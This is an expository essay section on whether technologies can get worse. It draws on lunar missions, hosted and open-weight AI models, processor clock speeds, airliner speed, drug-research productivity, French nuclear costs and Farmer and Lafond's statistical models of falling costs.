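The Apollo programme landed twelve people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has landed there since. Anyone who said in 1972 that lunar travel was the worst it would ever be would have been wrong almost at once, at least as measured by whether a person could go. The US government was Apollo's only customer, and when it stopped paying, the factories and launch crews moved on to other work.

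In April 2026, NASA's Artemis II mission took a crew around the Moon without landing, more than 53 years after the last Apollo flight. On 23 October, NASA (2026) confirmed that it plans to land astronauts with Artemis IV in 2028. Before that, in 2027, the Artemis III crew will practise docking their Orion capsule in Earth orbit with test versions of two landers, one from SpaceX and one from Blue Origin. NASA will not choose between the landers until testing makes the choice obvious, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). If the schedule holds, the gap between crewed landings will be about 56 years.

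Lost skill explains only part of this gap. For most of that time, nobody was paying for a landing. NASA's current goal is also harder than Apollo's, because it wants a permanent base near the lunar south pole, and SpaceX's lander has to refuel in Earth orbit on the way. But NASA says it is rebuilding skills it had handed over to contractors. Its staff recently redesigned, built and tested a fuel-line part in five months, for about a tenth of the cost an outside supplier had estimated.

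NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, thinks practice matters more at the moment than having the landers ready. In an interview that Infobae's *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia* (2026) reported in November, he said his priority for now is launching big rockets at least once a year. A team that launches every year has to keep its skills up, whereas Apollo's drawings could sit in an archive for decades without anyone learning to use them.

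Other space technology, including computers and satellites, got far better during the gap. Someone can therefore say that "space technology" has not got worse since 1972, even though it has for anyone who wants to go to the Moon. Similarly, airline passengers could no longer cross the Atlantic in under four hours after Concorde retired in 2003.

### Kept copies and hosted services

Software avoids the problem Henrich described, because a computer can copy a file perfectly. In his model, both α and β are then zero, so skill neither rises nor falls, and one person is enough to preserve it. Someone who has downloaded a program can keep using it after the developer releases something worse or goes bankrupt. The same is true of an *open-weight model*, an AI model whose developer publishes the numbers it learned in training (its "weights") so that others can run it on their own machines.

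Software can become unusable even when its file is intact, because the things it depends on age. An old program may need an operating system that no longer gets security fixes, or a chip that nobody makes any more. Emulators, programs that imitate old machines, solve many of these problems. They do not help much with a game that must contact its publisher's server to start, if the publisher has switched that server off. Large AI models also need expensive hardware, so many people who could download one could not run it.

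A perfect copy can also become less useful because the world has changed. A navigation program from 2015 still gives the directions it gave then, but some of the roads have changed. An AI model's built-in knowledge stops at about the time its developer collected the training data. A model that answered questions about tax rules correctly in 2025 will give the same answers in 2030, when many of them will be wrong. It would then be less useful to someone filling in a tax return, even though its score on a fixed test would stay the same.

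With a *hosted service*, the program runs on the owner's computers, and customers use it over the internet without ever having a copy. The owner can change the program, restrict it, raise its price or turn it off, as users of several AI chatbots have found. Customers can therefore lose access to an old version even if the owner keeps a copy.

This can happen even when the new version is better on average. Suppose a hosted translation service has 100 customers, and a new version is better for 90 of them and worse for the other 10. If the owner offers both versions, the 10 can stay with the old one and nobody is worse off. If the new version replaces the old, customers are better off on average, but 10 are worse off and their only alternative is to leave. The argument that the best available version cannot get worse fails here because the owner has removed the old version.

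Owners often have good reasons to withdraw an old version. It takes up hardware and staff time, and it may have a security hole or a dangerous fault. Sometimes governments require it. Asbestos was cheap and resisted fire very well, but many countries banned it because it caused cancer. A builder who cared only about cost and fire resistance might have found the permitted materials worse for a while, but preventing cancer was more important.

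A customer of a hosted service can still fall back on the best system it could keep running by itself, though that system may be much worse than the one it uses every day. If an insurer uses a hosted system that gets 95% of claims right, and the best open-weight model it can run itself gets 90%, its accuracy is unlikely to fall below 90% for long, whatever the host does. If a rival host offers 94%, the insurer's accuracy would probably not fall as far as 90%, but the insurer cannot count on the rival as it can on a model it runs itself.

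### When the floor claim is safe

The floor claim is safe if users could go back to today's version whenever they wanted, for as long as the claim is supposed to hold. In practice, this means that:

- The users have a working copy, or several independent suppliers can make one. A description on paper is not enough unless someone has recently used it to make the thing.
- Enough people still use the technology to pay for its parts and repairs, and to keep training newcomers in any skills that have to pass from person to person.
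- Nobody can force the users to switch to a newer version.
- The technology does the job as well as before even though the world has changed, or someone keeps it up to date.

Many ordinary products meet these conditions for the next year or two, but far fewer will meet them for the rest of a listener's life, the period Kevin Weil's version of the slogan covers. In AI, the claim is most likely to hold for an open-weight model that runs on a machine the user controls and does a job that changes little, such as sorting old documents. It is much less likely to hold for a monthly chatbot subscription.

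A company that relies on a hosted model can reduce its risk by getting a contract that keeps the version it has tested available for a fixed number of years. It should also choose a backup that it can run itself and use it for real work from time to time, because a backup that nobody has used for years may not work when needed.

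## Why some technologies stopped improving

Even a technology that keeps all its gains can stop improving. Processor clock speeds and airliner speeds both stalled after decades of fast growth, while drug research became less productive and nuclear construction more expensive. These cases show what can cause a stall and how much warning people had, but they can't show how common stalls are, because they are well known for having disappointed people.

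### Processor clock speed

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. In 1990, Intel's fastest desktop chip took 33 million steps a second (33 MHz). By late 2004, its Pentium 4 took 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz), an increase of about 40% a year. Intel's fastest desktop chip in 2024 reached only 6.2 GHz, and only in short bursts. At the earlier rate, chips would have reached about 110 GHz by late 2014.

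The earlier growth depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM set out in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor s and lower the voltage by the same factor, C also falls by s, and the transistor can switch s times as fast. Its power use changes by:

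(1/s) × (1/s²) × s = 1/s²

The transistor's area also shrinks to 1/s² of what it was, so each square millimetre of chip gives off as much heat as before. Each new generation could therefore run faster without better cooling.

This worked only as long as the voltage kept falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as engineers lower the voltage at which it turns on. By the early 2000s, they could not lower that voltage much further. If V stays the same, the power per transistor is multiplied by (1/s) × 1 × s = 1, so it doesn't fall, and the heat from each square millimetre rises by a factor of s². With a typical s of 1.4, that heat roughly doubles each generation.

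Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they built chips with several processors working side by side. In November 2005, the world's fastest supercomputer, BlueGene/L, did about 281 trillion calculations a second. In November 2024, El Capitan did about 6,200 times as many, although its processors ran at only 1.8 GHz, compared with 0.7 GHz for BlueGene/L. Part of that gain came from building a bigger machine, which uses about 20 times as much electricity, but performance per watt still rose roughly 300-fold.

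Extra processors helped some users more than others. If a tenth of a program's work has to happen one step after another, adding processors can never make the program more than ten times as fast. People who render films or train AI models can split most of their work into parts that run at the same time. Old accounting programs often can't be split this way, and those programs stopped getting much faster when clock speeds stalled.

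The physical problem was visible long beforehand. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that leakage would not shrink with everything else, and in 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, a senior Intel executive, warned that chips were on course to become as hot for their size as a nuclear reactor. Intel still expected the Pentium 4's design to reach about 10 GHz. Engineers had got around heat problems before, and nobody could be sure they would fail this time. Clock speeds began to slow only about two years before they stalled. The top speed doubled between late 2000 and late 2002, then rose by only a quarter in the next two years.

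### Airliner speed

The Douglas DC-3, the most successful airliner of the 1930s, cruised at a little over 300 km/h. The Boeing 707, which began carrying passengers in 1958, cruised at roughly 900 km/h. The Boeing 787, which entered service in 2011, cruises at about the same speed as the 707.

Airliners stopped getting faster partly because an aircraft approaching the speed of sound creates shock waves that sharply increase drag, so a little more speed takes a lot more fuel. But this drag was not a ceiling like the one leakage put on clock speed, because from 1976 Concorde carried about 100 passengers at a time at twice the speed of sound. That is almost exactly the speed airliners would have reached by then if the trend from the DC-3 to the 707 had continued.

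Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. It also made a sonic boom, and the United States had banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973. That left mainly ocean routes, and only 14 of the aircraft entered airline service. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003 because too few people were buying tickets and maintenance was getting more expensive. An UnHerd opinion piece about abandoned technologies links the retirement to the fatal crash near Paris in 2000, but the airlines had resumed flights in late 2001 after the crash grounded the fleet.

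In 2001, Boeing offered airlines the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound, up to about 15% faster than other jets. The airlines preferred lower fuel bills, so Boeing dropped the plan at the end of 2002 and turned to the more economical aircraft that became the 787. Airliners therefore kept improving in fuel use, range and safety but did not get faster.

As of 2026, no airline offers supersonic flights. The American company Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier with a small test aircraft in January 2025 and hopes to have an airliner in service around the end of the decade. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. NASA's X-59, an experimental aircraft designed to soften the sonic boom to a thump, made its first flight that October. Boom's planned airliner would fly at 1.7 times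 the speed of sound, which is slower than Concorde flew in 1976.

People could have predicted the noise problem. In 1964, the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for about six months to see how residents would react, and thousands complained. The rise in oil prices in 1973 was much harder to predict. In the 1960s, Boeing thought supersonic aircraft would take over long-distance passenger travel, so it put the 747's cockpit above the main deck to allow the aircraft to carry freight later.

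### New drugs per research dollar

In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues named a long decline in the productivity of drug research "Eroom's law". "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research spending fell about a hundredfold, halving roughly every nine years.

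The FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, while the industry spent more and more on each one. This is puzzling because the tools of research got much better. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* points out that some became orders of magnitude cheaper over the same period, and that DNA sequencing improved faster than computer chips.

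His main explanation is that the industry's past successes made its later work harder. When the patent on a good drug runs out, other companies sell generic copies, often for about a tenth of the original price. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%. A new drug for the same disease then has to be better than a cheap one that already works. Research money has therefore moved to diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's.

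In those diseases, laboratory tests are often bad at predicting what will help a patient. Scannell argues that better predictions are generally worth more than testing tens or even hundreds of times as many substances. Suppose, for example, that 10 out of 1,000 substances work. A good laboratory test passes 9 of those 10, along with 1% of the 990 that don't work, so about half of the substances that go on to human trials will succeed. A poor test passes 6 of the 10 and 30% of the rest, which sends about 300 substances into trials to find 6 that work. Automation might let a company run the poor test on 10,000 substances, but it would still need about 50 human trials for every success, and human trials account for most of the spending.

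Scannell also thinks the industry gave up some methods that had worked well. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers experimented on patients in ways that would horrify people today. Productivity therefore fell partly because researchers began treating patients decently, and few people would want to reverse that change.

Patients kept the old drugs during this decline, and most of those drugs got cheaper. Someone who said in 1950 that treatment for high blood pressure was the worst it would ever be would have been right, but the same claim about the cost of finding the next drug would have been wrong, because that cost rose for the next sixty years.

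The decline stopped around 2010, and approvals have roughly doubled since. Scannell calls the improvement modest compared with the earlier fall, and notes that each new drug now suits fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. Many of these have a simple genetic cause, which makes it easier to build a laboratory test that predicts well. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials, found that efficiency had stabilised but that too many drugs still failed in late trials for this to count as a lasting recovery. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that 79 new active substances reached patients in 2025 and success rates held steady, but development took as long as at any point in the past decade.

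The expected return on drug research has recovered mainly because companies expect a few drugs to sell extremely well, not because drugs have become cheaper to develop. In Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, the return that large drug companies could expect on their late-stage research fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.5% in 2019, then rose to 7.0% in 2025. Without the new drugs for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%. The average cost of bringing a drug to market more than doubled over the whole period, from $1.19 billion to $2.67 billion.

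Anyone who divided drug approvals by spending could have seen the decline early. In 1980, an article in the journal *Nature* asked what was slowing drug innovation, and another in 1982 speculated about an end to the search for new drugs. But better tools gave people a reason to expect a recovery, and in 1997 rapid progress against AIDS led some to announce a new golden age. Every edition of Deloitte's report named some technology, from genomics to AI, that might solve the problem, and each technology took longer to help than optimists expected. The cost of DNA sequencing would have been a misleading measure of progress, because sequencing was not what limited the supply of new drugs.

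### The cost of building a nuclear reactor

Engineers usually expect a technology to get cheaper as they build more of it, an effect known as *learning by doing*. France's nuclear programme seemed ideal for this because a single state-owned utility, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered reactors in large batches of similar design under stable regulation. France built 58 reactors between 1971 and 1999, which came to supply nearly 80% of its electricity.

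The last reactors in France's nuclear program cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones, after adjusting for inflation, according to Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*. The cost per kilowatt rose from about 4,200 francs in the mid-1970s to about 14,500 in the 1990s, in 1998 francs. Grubler had no costs for individual reactors, so he inferred them from the total yearly spending of EDF, the French utility, and the dates of construction. Across 24 combinations of assumptions, his estimates of the increase ranged from threefold to 4.2-fold.

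Construction also got slower, as Grubler's figures for each type show.

| Reactor type | Number built | Years of construction | Average time to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 MW, American design | 34 | 1971–1987 | 63 to 67 months |
| 1,300 MW, American design | 8 | 1977–1986 | 78 months |
| 1,300 MW, with more French parts | 12 | 1979–1993 | 90 months |
| 1,500 MW, new French design (N4) | 4 | 1984–1999 | 126 months |

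Construction times barely changed while builders repeated the 900 MW design, but they rose each time the design changed. EDF wanted bigger reactors because it expected them to be cheaper per kilowatt, manufacturers wanted more French components, and the French atomic energy commission wanted technological leadership. Grubler blames the redesigns for much of the extra cost and thinks improved safety played only a small part. But costs were already rising by about 5% a year between 1974 and 1984, when many of the reactors under construction were still the 900 MW type, so the redesigns may not explain the whole increase. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), the journal version of his research, calls it a case of "negative learning by doing".

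The reactors' operating costs have been essentially flat since 1984, at about 0.13 francs per kilowatt-hour, although the reactors had to vary their output more often as they came to supply most of the country's power. A household supplied by an existing reactor could reasonably think the technology was holding up well, even as new reactors became much more expensive.

Costs rose even faster in the United States. Grubler reports increases of 10 to 15% a year above inflation there and in Germany. If that lasted ten years, it would multiply costs by between 2.6 and 4. For several decades, forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, as Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?*

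Other countries may have done better. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some periods. Costs fell in South Korea, for example, according to *Breakthrough's Nuclear Cost Paper Most Downloaded of the Year at Energy Policy* (2016), an announcement in Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to get more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, said in a summary of the same title as the paper that the main earlier studies had covered less than a third of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010.

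In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) argued that the original study relied on conveniently chosen data and ignored problems with the French figures. They also objected to its use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest by treating a reactor as if it were built in one night.

If a company borrows at 5% a year and spends evenly throughout construction, interest adds about 13% to the cost of a reactor that takes five years to build and about 29% to one that takes ten. Overnight costs leave out this interest, so they understate the cost of slow projects more than fast ones. In a country where construction was getting slower, adding interest could turn a small fall in cost into a rise. But it would also make fast builders look better compared with slow ones, so the objection does not by itself refute the claim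 that some countries controlled their costs much better than others.

If Lovering and colleagues are right, costs rose in France and the United States because of how those countries built reactors, and another country could avoid the same mistakes. That would matter to someone planning a reactor today, but the pace claim is still wrong for French and American buyers in the 1980s, who had to pay their own country's prices.

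EDF foresaw much of this. After its first large plant, at Fessenheim, took two years longer than planned, the company raised its cost forecasts. In 1978, it predicted that reactors would cost about 7,800 francs per kilowatt in 1985, almost exactly what Grubler estimates they did cost. But EDF and the government also kept predicting savings, first from larger reactors and then from the N4, that never came. By the 1990s, the official projections no longer reflected the N4's actual cost, even though insiders must have known it. Foreign buyers avoided the N4, and all nine reactors that France exported were of the original 900 MW type.

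### Why early growth says little about the ceiling

The S-shaped logistic curve has a simple equation. If x is the technology's level, L is its ceiling and k is its growth rate at the very beginning, the level rises each year by about:

k × x × (1 − x/L)

Dividing by x gives the growth rate, k(1 − x/L). The technology grows at 99% of its original rate when it is at 1% of the ceiling, and at 90% when it is at 10%, a slowdown that ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has halved, and the technology can double only once more.

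The table compares three technologies that start at a level of 1 and have the same k, 0.4 a year. The first has a ceiling of 100, the second has a ceiling of 1,000, and the third has no ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 36 | 52 | 55 |
| 15 | 80 | 288 | 403 |
| 20 | 97 | 749 | 2,981 |

After five years, the technology with a ceiling of 100 is only about 5% behind the one with a ceiling ten times as high, a gap too small to detect if measurements are off by 10%. Ten years later, the technology with the higher ceiling is more than three times as good. There is also little time to react, because with k at 0.4 in the equation, a technology goes from 10% to 90% of its ceiling in about 11 years.

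Knowing what causes a limit is usually more useful than studying the curve of past progress. In 2001, an engineer who understood how current leaks through transistors had a better reason to expect clock speeds to stall than anyone who had fitted a curve to them. A logistic curve of progress also can't describe a technology that gets worse, because it levels off but never falls. French reactors became more expensive, and drug research became less productive.

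### Whether technologies follow S-curves at all

Sood and Tellis, two marketing researchers, tested whether 14 technologies from four markets improved along a single S-shaped curve. According to the abstract of their 2005 paper, which Resource Connection (2005) reprinted, performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump, and rival technologies could overtake each other several times or never. This did not fit the single S-curve that many business books treat almost as a law, in which a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and then levels off.

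In lighting, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas-discharge lamps made a big advance and took the lead again. Someone who had fitted an S-curve during the flat period would have concluded that gas-discharge lamps had reached their ceiling. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) later turned this pattern into a forecasting model called "Step And Wait", an alternative to rules such as Moore's law.

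Other researchers think the flattening is real but temporary. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, argue that S-curves describe single components or product generations, and that when one levels off, another usually takes over. Over decades, they say, a whole technology improves by a roughly constant percentage each year. They cite research on the machines that print circuits onto chips, whose performance seemed to flatten but did not stay flat. Computing after 2005 fits this view well, because engineers found other ways to make computers faster when clock speed stalled.

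There are two reasons to be careful about using this to support the pace claim. Singh and colleagues define long-term progress by record-breaking results, so their measure cannot decline. A constant percentage improvement can also be very small. Because most technologies lack long performance records, they estimated the rates from patents. Their estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for some network software. Growth of 1.9% a year is exponential, but performance takes about 37 years to double, so few customers would notice the improvement.

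Both findings can also be true of the same technology. If performance stays flat for nine years and quadruples in the tenth, it has grown by an average of about 15% a year. A historian with a century of data might see steady growth, but a company whose three-year contract falls within the flat period will see no improvement. Even a reliable long-term rate is therefore a poor guide to the next few years.

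### Electric taxis and the return of electric cars

In 1897, Walter Bersey put a fleet of electric taxis on the streets of London. In UnHerd's account, Londoners called them Hummingbirds for their hum and their yellow and black paint. At central stations, hydraulic lifts swapped empty batteries for full ones in minutes. Bersey saw "no apparent limit" to what electrical engineers might hope for. Within two years, his taxis were gone. They were expensive and slower than horse-drawn cabs, and they often broke down or had accidents.

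UnHerd uses the Hummingbirds, electric cabs launched in London in 1897, as evidence that people can abandon a technology after adopting it, but by its own account electric cabs returned to the city in 2019. It calls this a pause of 122 years, which counts from the launch; the gap was about 120 years from when the Hummingbirds disappeared. Electric cars in general have also come back, and in 2024 they made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide, counting plug-in hybrids.

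The biggest change was in the battery. Bersey's cabs ran on lead-acid batteries, and lithium-ion batteries store several times as much energy per kilogram. Sony began selling them in 1991 for camcorders, and phone and laptop sales then funded years of improvements before carmakers bought the batteries in large numbers. Public subsidies and limits on exhaust emissions also helped.

Anyone who ran Bersey's electric cabs could see what was wrong with them within months. But no one could have known from the London cab trade in 1899 that the solution would come from portable electronics, or that it would take most of a century. Someone who said in 1897 that electric cabs would one day be better than horses would have been right, but Bersey's investors needed them to be better by 1899.

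## What past cost trends say about the chance of getting worse

Estimating how often technologies get worse requires collecting price histories for many of them, not just the famous disappointments, and checking how well each one's past would have predicted its future. Farmer and Lafond did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. For costs, the floor claim is that a technology will never cost more than it does today, after adjusting for inflation.

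### Coal, nuclear power and solar modules

Farmer and Lafond start with three sources of electricity whose prices went in different directions. Over about 150 years, the price of coal fluctuated by a factor of about three but had no long-term trend, and in the mid-2010s coal cost about what it had in 1890. Electricity from American nuclear plants became two to three times as expensive, for reasons that researchers still dispute. The price of a solar module fell by a factor of about 2,330, from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

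Solar modules got cheaper by an average of about 13% a year. Since 1980 the average has been about 10%, so even this technology improved more slowly in its later decades. Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have correctly predicted that modules would not become more expensive again, but would have overestimated how fast their price would fall.

*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) gives a reason why coal behaves differently. People trade coal as a commodity. If everyone knew that it would be much cheaper next year, traders could profit by selling now, which would lower today's price too. A predictable fall in price should therefore not last long.

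The earliest coal power stations turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. Over the next 80 years the American average rose more than tenfold, then stayed at 32 to 34% for half a century. New plants got cheaper to build until 1970, then more expensive until 1990, partly because of pollution controls. McNerney and colleagues conclude that even if construction costs started falling again, the price of coal would eventually determine the cost of coal-fired electricity.

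### A random walk with a trend

Farmer and Lafond's model works with the natural logarithm of cost, y, because equal changes in a logarithm are equal percentage changes in the cost. In its simplest form:

y(this year) = y(last year) − d + a random shock

Here d is the average yearly fall, or *drift*. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K, the *noise*. Costs typically fall by about 9.5% a year when d is 0.10 and by about 39% when d is 0.50.

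In this model, called a random walk with drift, the shocks add up. If a shortage makes a product 20% more expensive this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price. Many earlier researchers had instead drawn a straight line through the logarithms of the prices and assumed that any departure from it would soon disappear. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

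The chance of a higher cost follows directly. After τ years, the drift has lowered y by dτ. The shocks have added up to a random total with a standard deviation of K√τ, because independent shocks partly cancel out. The cost is higher than today's only if that total is more than dτ, so:

P(higher after τ years) = Φ(−d√τ / K)

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable, whose distribution is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond estimated a d of 0.10 and a K of 0.15. The chance that modules cost more than today is about 25% after one year and 2% after ten. If d were 0.02 and K were 0.10, the chance would be 42% after one year and still 26% after ten.

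When a technology's price tends to fall, the chance that it will be higher than today's shrinks the further ahead you look, because the downward drift grows in proportion to time and the noise only in proportion to the square root of time. For a commodity such as coal, whose price has no drift, that chance is 50% at any future date.

### The chance of ever getting worse

The slogan says "ever", which is a much stronger claim than saying that the cost will be lower in ten years. It fails if the cost is above today's in any later year, even if it falls again afterwards. The mathematician Frank Spitzer published an identity in 1956 that gives the chance of this never happening, provided that the shocks are independent:

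P(never higher) = exp(−Σ (1/n) Φ(−d√n / K)), summing over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on

For solar modules, the sum is about 0.44, so the chance that no later yearly price exceeds today's is 64%. For the technology with d = 0.02 and K = 0.10, the chance is 25%.

The table gives the chance of a higher cost for these two and three others. Farmer and Lafond estimated d and K for the four real technologies but did not calculate these probabilities, which come from putting their rounded estimates into the two formulas.

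| Technology | d | K | Higher after 1 year | Higher after 10 years | Higher in at least one later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 2% | almost 0 | 2% |
| DRAM memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | 12% | under 0.1% | 14% |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 25% | 2% | 36% |
| Imaginary slow improver | 0.02 | 0.10 | 42% | 26% | 75% |
| Onshore gas pipelines | 0.02 | 0.14 | 44% | 33% | 81% |

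The literal claim that a technology is now the worst it will ever be was reliable for transistor costs but not for gas pipeline costs, although both were falling on average. The chance of a later increase depends on how fast a cost falls on average compared with how much it fluctuates. Memory chips got cheaper nearly as fast as transistors, but their prices fluctuated more, so they were about seven times as likely to cost more at some later date.

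For solar modules, the 36% chance of ever costing more than today comes mostly from the 25% chance that they cost more next year. After a few years, the price has usually fallen so far that one bad year cannot bring it back to today's level. For the slow improver, later years account for 33 of the 75 percentage points. If a technology has no drift, Spitzer's sum grows without limit, and the cost is certain to exceed today's eventually.

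A failure of this kind may not matter much. If solar modules cost 3% more next year and 60% less in ten years, the slogan would be false, but few buyers would feel misled. The 25% chance matters to someone who has to buy next year, and the 2% chance matters to someone planning a power station for ten years' time.

### Testing the model on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested such forecasts against past prices. For each year in each price history, they estimated d and K using only the previous six years of prices, then forecast the cost for up to 20 years ahead. They compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what had happened.

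Even if the model is right, six years of prices can give a misleading estimate of the drift. With m yearly changes to learn from, the expected squared error of a forecast is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from not knowing the drift exactly. With m = 5 and a forecast 20 years ahead, the terms are 20 and 80, so four-fifths of the squared error comes from uncertainty about the drift.

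The errors grew with time about as this formula predicts, but were roughly twice as large. Farmer and Lafond concluded that the shocks were not independent and that a bad year was often followed by another. They added a persistence term, θ, so that a fraction of each year's shock repeats the year after. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well for forecasts of up to 20 years.

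The value of θ is a weak point, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the forecast errors, whereas direct estimates from the price histories averaged only about 0.25. Still, one value had to match the errors at 20 different horizons, and there was no guarantee that any value would. At long horizons, costs also tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted, although for forecasts up to 11 years ahead this bias was small enough that it could be due to chance.

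### Solar modules in 2030

Farmer and Lafond then used the model to forecast solar prices from 2013. They put the chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%. The simple formula gives only 0.3%. It predicts that the logarithm of the price will fall by 1.7 over 17 years. The combined shocks over that period have a standard deviation of 0.15 × √17, or about 0.62, so they would have to raise the price by 2.7 standard deviations to cancel the fall.

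The forecast is more cautious because it allows for two things the simple formula leaves out. Allowing only for uncertainty about the drift, which Farmer and Lafond estimated from 33 yearly changes, raises the chance from 0.3% to 1.3%. Allowing only for persistent shocks raises it to 2.2%, because a run of bad years does more damage than the same number of scattered ones. With both, the standard deviation grows to about 1.03 and the chance rises to 5.0%, more than 15 times the simple formula's figure.

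Solar module prices have since fallen faster than the middle of the forecast, which was about 27 cents a watt for 2024, in 2013 dollars. By the end of 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for roughly 10 cents a watt. That figure is not exactly comparable with the older price series, because it is a wholesale price in a glutted market and buyers in countries with import tariffs paid much more. But wholesale prices would have to rise about tenfold by 2030 to return to their 2013 level.

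The fall was interrupted in 2021, when a shortage of purified silicon made solar modules more expensive than they had been in 2020. A prediction in 2020 that modules would never cost more would have been wrong within about a year, although by late 2023 they were cheaper than ever. Early, temporary failures like this one account for most of the 36%.

One good outcome does not show that 5% was the right figure, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen either. The thousands of forecasts for other technologies are better evidence for the method, provided that those technologies were a fair sample.

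### How the 53 technologies got into the data

Farmer and Lafond took most of their price histories from a Santa Fe Institute database, whose compilers had collected whatever they could find in the literature. Removing near-duplicates left 66 technologies. Farmer and Lafond then dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, because they wanted to study technologies that improve. The 13 included nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar and gas pipelines.

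Farmer and Lafond had removed the technologies that showed no clear improvement, so the final 53 can't be used to estimate how often technologies fail to improve. In the larger set, one in five showed no clear improvement. But only two of these, crude oil and nuclear electricity, had costs that rose on average. For most of the others, the average fall was too small or too erratic to distinguish from zero.

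Dropping the 13 also gives the tests a small advantage over a real forecaster. Each forecast used only earlier prices, but Farmer and Lafond looked at a technology's whole history when deciding whether to include it. Someone forecasting the cost of American nuclear power in the 1970s could not have used its later cost increases as a reason to leave it out. When Farmer and Lafond repeated the test on random halves of the 53, the errors grew in much the same way, but this cannot show how well the method would have done on the other 13.

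They also found that technologies that improved faster had noisier costs, and knew of no reason to expect this. Their test for improvement may partly explain it. With 15 yearly changes, a technology passes only if K is less than about three times d. A product whose cost falls by 2% a year must therefore have fairly steady costs to pass, while one whose cost falls by 40% a year can have very erratic costs. This means the technologies most likely to be missing are slow, noisy ones such as gas pipelines, which are also the most likely to break the floor claim.

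The 53 are an odd mixture in other ways too. Farmer and Lafond classify 39 of them as chemicals, and most of those price histories stop around 1972 because they come from a Boston Consulting Group book published that year. They therefore miss the 1973 oil shock, which made the raw materials for many of these chemicals much more expensive. Only four of the 53 are kinds of computer hardware. A product that failed after three years would not have left a long enough price history to use, so products that lasted are over-represented even among the original 66.

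Quality improvements create a bias in the other direction. A television set from late in the data was much better than an early one, so the change in price understates how much the technology improved. Farmer and Lafond could not adjust for this across all the products they studied, and they expect better data would make the forecasts more accurate.

The solar forecast was still reasonable. By 2013, solar modules had already been getting cheaper for decades, so it was fair to compare them with other technologies that had a record of falling costs. The same comparison would be unfair for a new product, because nobody yet knows whether it belongs with the 53 technologies that had such a record or the 13 that didn't.

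### If production matters more than time

According to Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. A trend measured in years can obscure this link to production by suggesting that time itself makes things cheaper. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested forecasts based on Wright's law for 51 products and technologies.

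The two methods usually gave similar results because the total number produced tended to grow by a fairly steady percentage each year. If that total doubles every three years, "20% cheaper with every doubling" and "20% cheaper every three years" are the same forecast. The forecasts differ when the total starts growing faster or slower.

Suppose a product gets 20% cheaper each time the total ever made doubles, and that total grows by 30% a year. Its cost then falls by about 8% a year. With a K of 0.10, the chance that it costs more in ten years is about 0.4%. If growth drops to 5% a year, the cost falls by only 1.6% a year, and that chance rises to about 31%. The floor claim becomes much riskier because customers are buying fewer, even if the engineers are as good as before.

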